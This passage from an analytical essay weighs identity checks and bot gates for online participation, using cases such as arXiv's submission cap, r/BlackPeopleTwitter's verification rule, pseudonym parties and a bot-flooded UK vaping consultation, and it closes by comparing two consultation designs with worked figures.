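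"Chilling effect" is the legal term for people staying silent because they fear the consequences of speaking. It is hard to measure because nobody can count the posts people decided not to write. The lower return rate and the deletions in South Korea are consistent with a chilling effect, but people may also have left because verification was a nuisance. Evidence from China is ambiguous in the same way. Only about 19 million of the 300 million users of the microblog Sina Weibo had registered their real names by a March 2012 deadline.

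Identification can also improve what people post. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* found that information on a Chinese investment platform became more reliable after it introduced real-name checks, compared with a similar platform that had not yet done so. Deterring investors from spreading false tips may be justified, but this result is weak evidence about political speech, where people may fear punishment for telling the truth. MIT Media Lab's *The Real Name Fallacy* argues that, on balance, experiments don't show that real names consistently improve behaviour, and that requiring them could worsen harassment and discrimination.

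There is particularly little research on how central identity systems affect political participation. The National Democratic Institute's *Assessing the Impacts of Digital ID on Civic and Political Participation* notes this gap, but warns that governments could use such systems to coerce marginalised communities.

### Which protections limit which powers

Supporters of personhood credentials usually propose four protections, and each limits some powers better than others.

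| Protection | Refusing enrolment | Revoking a credential | Choosing who counts | Learning who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several issuers | Strong, if they use different evidence | Strong, if websites accept the others | Weak, because websites still choose | Some, because people can avoid an issuer they distrust |
| Legal oversight | Strong, if courts are independent | Strong, if courts are independent | Some, if the law requires alternatives | Some, but the law can also force disclosure |
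| Audits | Can reveal unfair patterns | Can reveal unfair patterns | Can expose fake credentials | Can check what data an issuer keeps |
| Unlinkability | None | Little | None | Strong, for the credential itself |

Having several issuers helps only if they are independent. If all of them require the same national identity card, the state can exclude someone from every issuer by refusing the card. Issuers might also compare records to stop people from getting more than one credential. Adler and colleagues recognise that this is a problem for anyone who chose one issuer specifically to avoid another. Holding several credentials would also give banned users another way to return, whether or not they deserved the ban.

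Courts can limit all four powers. A South Korean court struck down a national identity requirement, and India's Supreme Court stopped banks from insisting on Aadhaar to open an account. But the Korean rule had been in force for five years by then, and courts offer little protection where the government controls them.

Audits can stop abuse only if someone acts on the findings. Unlinkability also makes some audits harder, because an auditor can't follow one person across websites to see whether all of them refused access.

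Unlinkability protects the author of an anonymous post from an issuer that wants to punish them, because the issuer can't tell whose credential to revoke. It doesn't protect someone whom the government already knows as a critic. An issuer could make itself unable to single out a critic's credential for revocation by recording that an identity number has been used without recording which credential was issued for it. But it then couldn't easily cancel a stolen credential, and it could still refuse to renew the critic's credential when it expired.

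## Safeguards, and measures that do not shut people out

An operator can make a gate less harmful by offering another way in to the people it blocks and by finding out which groups they come from. Often the operator doesn't need a gate. Limiting how much each person submits can reduce the volume of submissions without checking who is human, and a regulator that surveys a random sample of the public doesn't need to know how many of the comments it receives are genuine. These measures also burden some people more than others, but they rarely exclude anyone completely.

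### A second way in

A second way to verify reduces false rejections only if it works for people who fail the first. Suppose a selfie check and a document check each wrongly reject 10% of people, and passing either one is enough. If the failures are independent, only 1% of people fail both, but if the same people fail both checks, adding the second helps nobody. A second option also helps attackers, who can use whichever check is easier to cheat.

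Verification routes run by different organisations limit any one issuer's power to refuse people. They may also shorten queues, as New Jersey's in-person option for unemployment claims seems to have done.

Public bodies have a particular reason to keep an offline route, since people can't use a different provider. In April 2026, Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which hears appeals about requests for environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email and now takes them only by web form or post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the office had received long AI-generated submissions full of mistakes and irrelevant material. Staff hoped the form's word limit would help, although one pointed out that people could paste AI text into it. Another raised the office's duties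 under equality law and suggested encouraging people to use the form while keeping the other methods.

Continuing to accept appeals by post protects people without internet access, but it doesn't help someone who can manage email and struggles with web forms. The office told TheStory.ie it had no evidence that automated appeals were a risk, and each appeal already costs €50. Its problem was the length and quality of the text, so it could perhaps have asked people to email a one-page summary instead.

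### Appeals that arrive in time

An appeal to a human can reverse a false rejection or a wrongful ban, but it helps the person take part only if reviewers decide it before the discussion ends. If a consultation lasts 30 days and an appeal takes 40, someone who wins the appeal has still missed the consultation. One solution is to admit the person provisionally if nobody has ruled within, say, five days. Such guarantees seem to be rare.

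arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, does let authors appeal when its moderators decline a paper. But it may require a conventional journal to accept the paper first, which can take many months, and it gives no feedback with its final decision.

AI also adds to the work of hearing appeals. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the British newspaper's reporting, describes UK institutions struggling with a surge of AI-written complaints, which researchers call "agentic flooding". A Labour Party employee who handles correspondence estimated that AI had helped write half of the emails the party receives.

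The gate in the earlier example refuses 400,000 bots and 33,000 people. If a tenth of each group appealed and each appeal took five minutes, staff would need about 3,600 hours, or two people working full time for a year, and would spend most of it on appeals from bots. An operator that promises quick decisions has to pay for that work or use an appeal process that is harder to automate, such as a visit to a library. A visit will be difficult for some of the people who most need to appeal, so it shouldn't be the only option.

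### Fewer checks, for a limited time

A site can leave reading and ordinary posting open and check people only before higher-stakes actions, such as voting. This reduces the number of people it can wrongly refuse and minimizes its record of who read what. The operator still decides which actions count as high-stakes and may add more later.

An end date limits an operator's power to keep a gate for some other purpose, such as advertising revenue, and prompts a review of whether the gate still stops bots. Temporary gates can end, as one did at SocArXiv, a server for social science papers. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most papers about AI models because its moderators were under pressure and it needed time to write a policy. The pause lasted about three months, according to its director, Cohen (2026). It applied to papers on that topic regardless of author, so people with good papers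 on AI models had to post them elsewhere in the meantime.

### Measuring refusals by group

A site can have a research organisation test how its gate affects different groups. The organisation knows which groups its volunteers belong to and gives the site only the totals. If the site instead asked every visitor about their race, disabilities and first language, it would create a more sensitive record than many gates do.

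The number of volunteers needed depends on the size of the gap researchers want to detect. They need about 70 people from each group to distinguish a refusal rate of 2% from one of 15%, but about 3,800 from each to distinguish 2% from 3%. Both figures allow a one-in-five chance of missing a real gap and a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm. A modest study can therefore find severe discrimination, but small gaps and small groups are hard to study. Paid volunteers may also persist where ordinary visitors would give up, and the results will soon be out of date if a site changes its gate every month.

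A site can also survey people it has already confirmed are human, without learning anyone's individual answer. In a method called randomised response, each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands on heads, they truthfully answer a question such as "Do you use a screen reader?" If it lands on tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. But if *y* is the share of people who answer "yes", the true share is:

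*t* = 2*y* − ½

If 30% of a forum's members answer "yes", about 10% use a screen reader. If 47.5% of the members admitted on appeal answer "yes", about 45% of them use one, so the gate is probably refusing screen-reader users far too often.

The coin tosses add noise. When the true share is 10%, the survey needs about nine times as many people as a direct question to be equally precise. The survey also leaves out people who never appealed, who may have fared worst under the gate.

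Publishing the results would limit an operator's discretion, because the effect of a stricter cut-off would show up in the next figures. NIST already publishes the error rates of face recognition software for different groups, but those come from laboratory tests. Websites don't seem to publish comparable figures for the people they refuse.

### A community that asks for photos of skin

Some communities use gates to protect their members from other people. William Frey (2026) studied Black online communities that required people to submit photos of their skin or apply to take part as allies. Reviewing the applications took a lot of time and energy, according to a post by Frey's collaborator J. Nathan Matias (2026).

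*Governance of the Black Experience on Reddit* (Smith, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) explains why one forum did this. r/BlackPeopleTwitter, where users share screenshots of funny or insightful posts by Black people, had more than 3 million subscribers when the rule began as an April Fool's joke in 2019. At first, only people verified as Black could post, which caused outrage, according to The Daily Beast's *Reddit's BlackPeopleTwitter forum wants to know if its users are actually white*.

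The moderators kept a milder version. They had been locking discussions that filled up with rule-breaking comments, which stopped everyone from commenting. Now they could restrict those discussions to verified users and leave the rest of the forum open. To get verified, a person photographs their forearm beside paper showing their username, the date and the time, uploads the picture to an image-sharing site and sends the moderators a link. Black users get a visible check mark. Other people of colour and white allies can also qualify, but don't get the mark.

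In December 2021, Smith and colleagues surveyed the forum's users and received 250 valid responses. Without being asked about the rule, 66 people brought it up, with 40 in favour and 26 against. Half of the supporters and half of the opponents were Black. Supporters valued knowing that most comments came from Black people and saw the rule as protection from harassment and unwanted opinions.

Opponents found the verification process invasive or too much work. One Black user had never verified because there were "too many things to go through", so they often could not comment. A white user reported asking to join three times, getting no answer, and then being permanently banned. The respondents were volunteers, so their answers can't be used to estimate how common either view is or how many applicants the moderators wrongly refused.

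The gate protected something members valued, and it kept open some discussions that moderators would otherwise have closed. But a forearm is a crude proxy for being Black, especially for people with light skin. The photo also links a username to a person's race on another company's website, and an image generator could probably fake such a photo now.

### Vouching networks

In a vouching network such as BrightID, members confirm that they know one another, and software examines the pattern of connections. Real people usually have links to many parts of the network. Someone who creates a thousand fake accounts can have them vouch for each other, but those accounts connect to everyone else only through the few real people who have vouched for them. The software looks for such clusters and marks them as suspect.

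In a 2022 talk, Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, argued that this kind of analysis catches one type of attack and misses other realistic ones (Ford (2022), in *Digital Personhood*). For example, if thousands of members each vouched for two fake friends, no suspicious cluster would form.

The software can also mistake real people for fakes. A newly arrived refugee family may know almost nobody but each other, which looks much like a small cluster of fake accounts. Someone who lives alone and has lost touch with friends may have nobody to ask.

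arXiv has used a simpler form of vouching since January 2026. New authors need an endorsement from an existing author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough, Gault (2026) reports. This is easy for a student whose supervisor already posts there, and much harder for a researcher at a university where nobody does.

### Pseudonym parties

Ford's own proposal, first published with a co-author in 2008, uses the fact that nobody can be in two places at once:

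1. People gather in an enclosed area at one of many local events, all with the same deadline.
2. At the deadline, the organisers close the entrances.
3. Each person receives one digital token on the way out, without giving a name.

The token works online for a limited time, and people renew it by attending another event. Ford suggests combining the events with concerts, festivals, religious services or the distribution of humanitarian aid, since people gather for those anyway.

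He also has a defence against people who buy or extort tokens. Each attendee, alone in a booth, gets one real token and some decoys. All of them appear to work, but only the real one counts, and only the attendee knows which it is. Buyers therefore can't tell whether a token is real. This could discourage the kind of account renting that overwhelmed Idena, though an operator could still pay people he trusted.

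Ford's group at EPFL has built prototypes with students, but these are far from showing that the system would work for a country. Newcomers need no friends or identity documents, which is an advantage over vouching. But people who are housebound, in prison, caring for someone or working at the deadline could miss out. Ford would hold events at hospitals and care homes, which would help some of them. A single worldwide deadline would also fall in the middle of the night for some people. Ford suggests either varying the time or dividing the world into about three regions, though someone who flew between regions might then collect more than one token.

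### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

The effort of writing used to limit how much one person could send. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 50 processes affected by the loss of such limits, including public comments, grant proposals and letters to elected officials. A rate limit restores a cap on volume without testing whether the sender is human or used AI.

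On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. It had received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when it also received almost 9,000 support tickets. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

arXiv presents the limit as fair to most authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time. Other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result, Gault reports.

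Submissions still rose 4.4% from September to October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Over the previous two years, they had grown by an average of 2.8% a month. At that rate, October's total would have been about 41,500.

One month of data can't show whether the cap works, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, and submissions vary with the academic calendar. The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of success, because it can rise even under a perfectly enforced cap if more people submit one paper each. Better evidence would be several months of figures on moderators' delays and on how many people reach the limit, compared with the same months in earlier years.

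The arXiv cap of two submissions a month burdens some researchers more than others. It applies to whoever submits the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. A prolific researcher who works alone can't do that. Rejected papers also count toward the cap, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A newcomer who twice misjudges what arXiv accepts therefore has to wait until the next month.

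A cap also needs some way to stop people from opening more accounts. arXiv uses its endorsement rule for this. An anonymous forum might have to limit each network address instead, so everyone at a library could end up sharing one allowance.

### Slower reach, labels and judging conduct

A forum can show posts from new accounts to fewer people until those accounts have behaved well for a few weeks. This limits what new fake accounts can do, and the disadvantage to real people is temporary. But an attacker can open accounts months in advance, and in a consultation that lasts only a month, the delay would shut newcomers out of most of the discussion.

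Labels let readers decide for themselves how to treat AI-assisted work. arXiv, for example, allows authors to use AI tools but expects them to report any significant use. Labelling depends on honesty, though, and if readers mark down labelled work, someone who admits that a chatbot translated their comment does worse than someone who hides it.

Moderators can also ignore who or what is posting and judge only the conduct. An account that sends the same insult to 300 people deserves a ban whether a person or a program runs it. This approach requires no identity documents, but moderators can act only after the harm has begun.

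Neither repeated text nor a high number of responses is enough to prove that accounts are fake. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reports that 26% of individual vapers' responses to a government consultation contained template text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. Many of the senders may have been real people who agreed with it. The Critic, a British opinion magazine, rejected claims that bots were behind 18,480 responses to an EU consultation on tobacco and vape taxes, pointing out that 4.6 million people had answered one about changing the clocks. A regulator can avoid many of these disputes by treating identical comments as one argument instead of counting them as votes.

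### A British consultation on vaping

In 2023, the UK government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping without an effective gate against bots. The health department later classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) as coming from bots, and nearly all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Four in five of the remaining respondents supported restrictions, so removing the bots reversed the apparent result, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). If all the remaining respondents answered that question, support would have been about 19% with the bots included.

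*Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that the government left the flagged responses out of its analysis. Filtering afterwards worked reasonably well here and spared everyone an identity check. But the attack was crude. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two of the flagged responses answered exactly three questions, and none contained any written text. Ticking boxes doesn't require a language model, although headlines blamed AI. Large numbers of varied, well-written comments would be much harder to filter.

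The study could not verify the department's classification. A real person who cared only about vapes and skipped the other questions might have looked like a bot, and would probably never have known that officials had discarded their answers.

### Two designs for the next consultation

Suppose a regulator planning a consultation expects comments from 20,000 real people and 200,000 AI-written comments from fake ones. Of the real people, 60% support the proposed rule, while all the fake comments oppose it. The numbers here are assumptions chosen to illustrate the trade-offs.

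In the first design, everyone must pass a document check, and the regulator counts the comments for and against. One group, perhaps recent immigrants, makes up 2,000 of the 20,000 people. Half of this group give up when asked for a document, and the check rejects 20% of those who continue. Among everyone else, 30% give up, and the check rejects 4% of those who continue. The check also lets through 1% of the fakes.

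In the second design, anyone can comment without giving a name, and the regulator uses the comments only for arguments and evidence. Staff read 5,000 of them, chosen at random. To measure opinion, the regulator invites 10,000 people drawn at random from the population to answer a survey online, by post or by phone, and 2,000 reply.

Each document check costs £1, and so does the staff time to read one comment. The survey costs £3 per invitation plus £10 for each person who replies.

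| | Document check and a count | Open comments and a random survey |
|---|---|---|
| Real people able to comment | 12,896 of 20,000 | All 20,000 |
| Fake comments | 2,000 admitted and counted | 200,000 admitted, none counted |
| Measured support (true figure 60%) | 52% | 60%, give or take 2 points, if those who reply are typical |
| Cost | £30,000 to £228,000 | £55,000 |
| Data kept | Proof of identity for each commenter, possibly linked to their opinion | Contact details for the people invited |

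In the first design, a gate that stops 99% of fakes still lets in enough to move the result by eight points. The regulator pays for every failed check, so the cost depends partly on how many fakes the attacker submits. The immigrants' share of the real comments also falls from 10% to 6%.

The second design also has errors. If 22% of supporters reply to the survey but only 18% of opponents do, the survey will show about 65% support. Recent immigrants may also be less likely to reply. If 100 of them do, they will make up 5% of the answers instead of 10%. Because the regulator knows their share of the population, it can correct this by giving their answers about twice the weight. However, the margin of error for that group alone would be about 10 points. A sample drawn from a list of addresses would miss homeless people, whom a document check often excludes too.

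Reading a random sample of 5,000 comments is also risky. Staff would almost certainly see a point that 200 people had made, but if only one engineer had noticed a dangerous flaw in the rule, that comment would have just a 2% chance of being in the sample. Software could group all the comments by argument so that staff could read at least one from each group, provided it identified the engineer's point as new. The regulator could also hold public hearings, in person and by phone, for people with evidence to give.

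On these assumptions, the second design is better for a regulator that wants to know what it has overlooked and what the public thinks. That design can't replace a petition that legally needs a certain number of signatures, because each must come from a different person. Organisers of such a petition would still need an identity check, and should offer a postal route and an appeal that is decided before the signatures are due.
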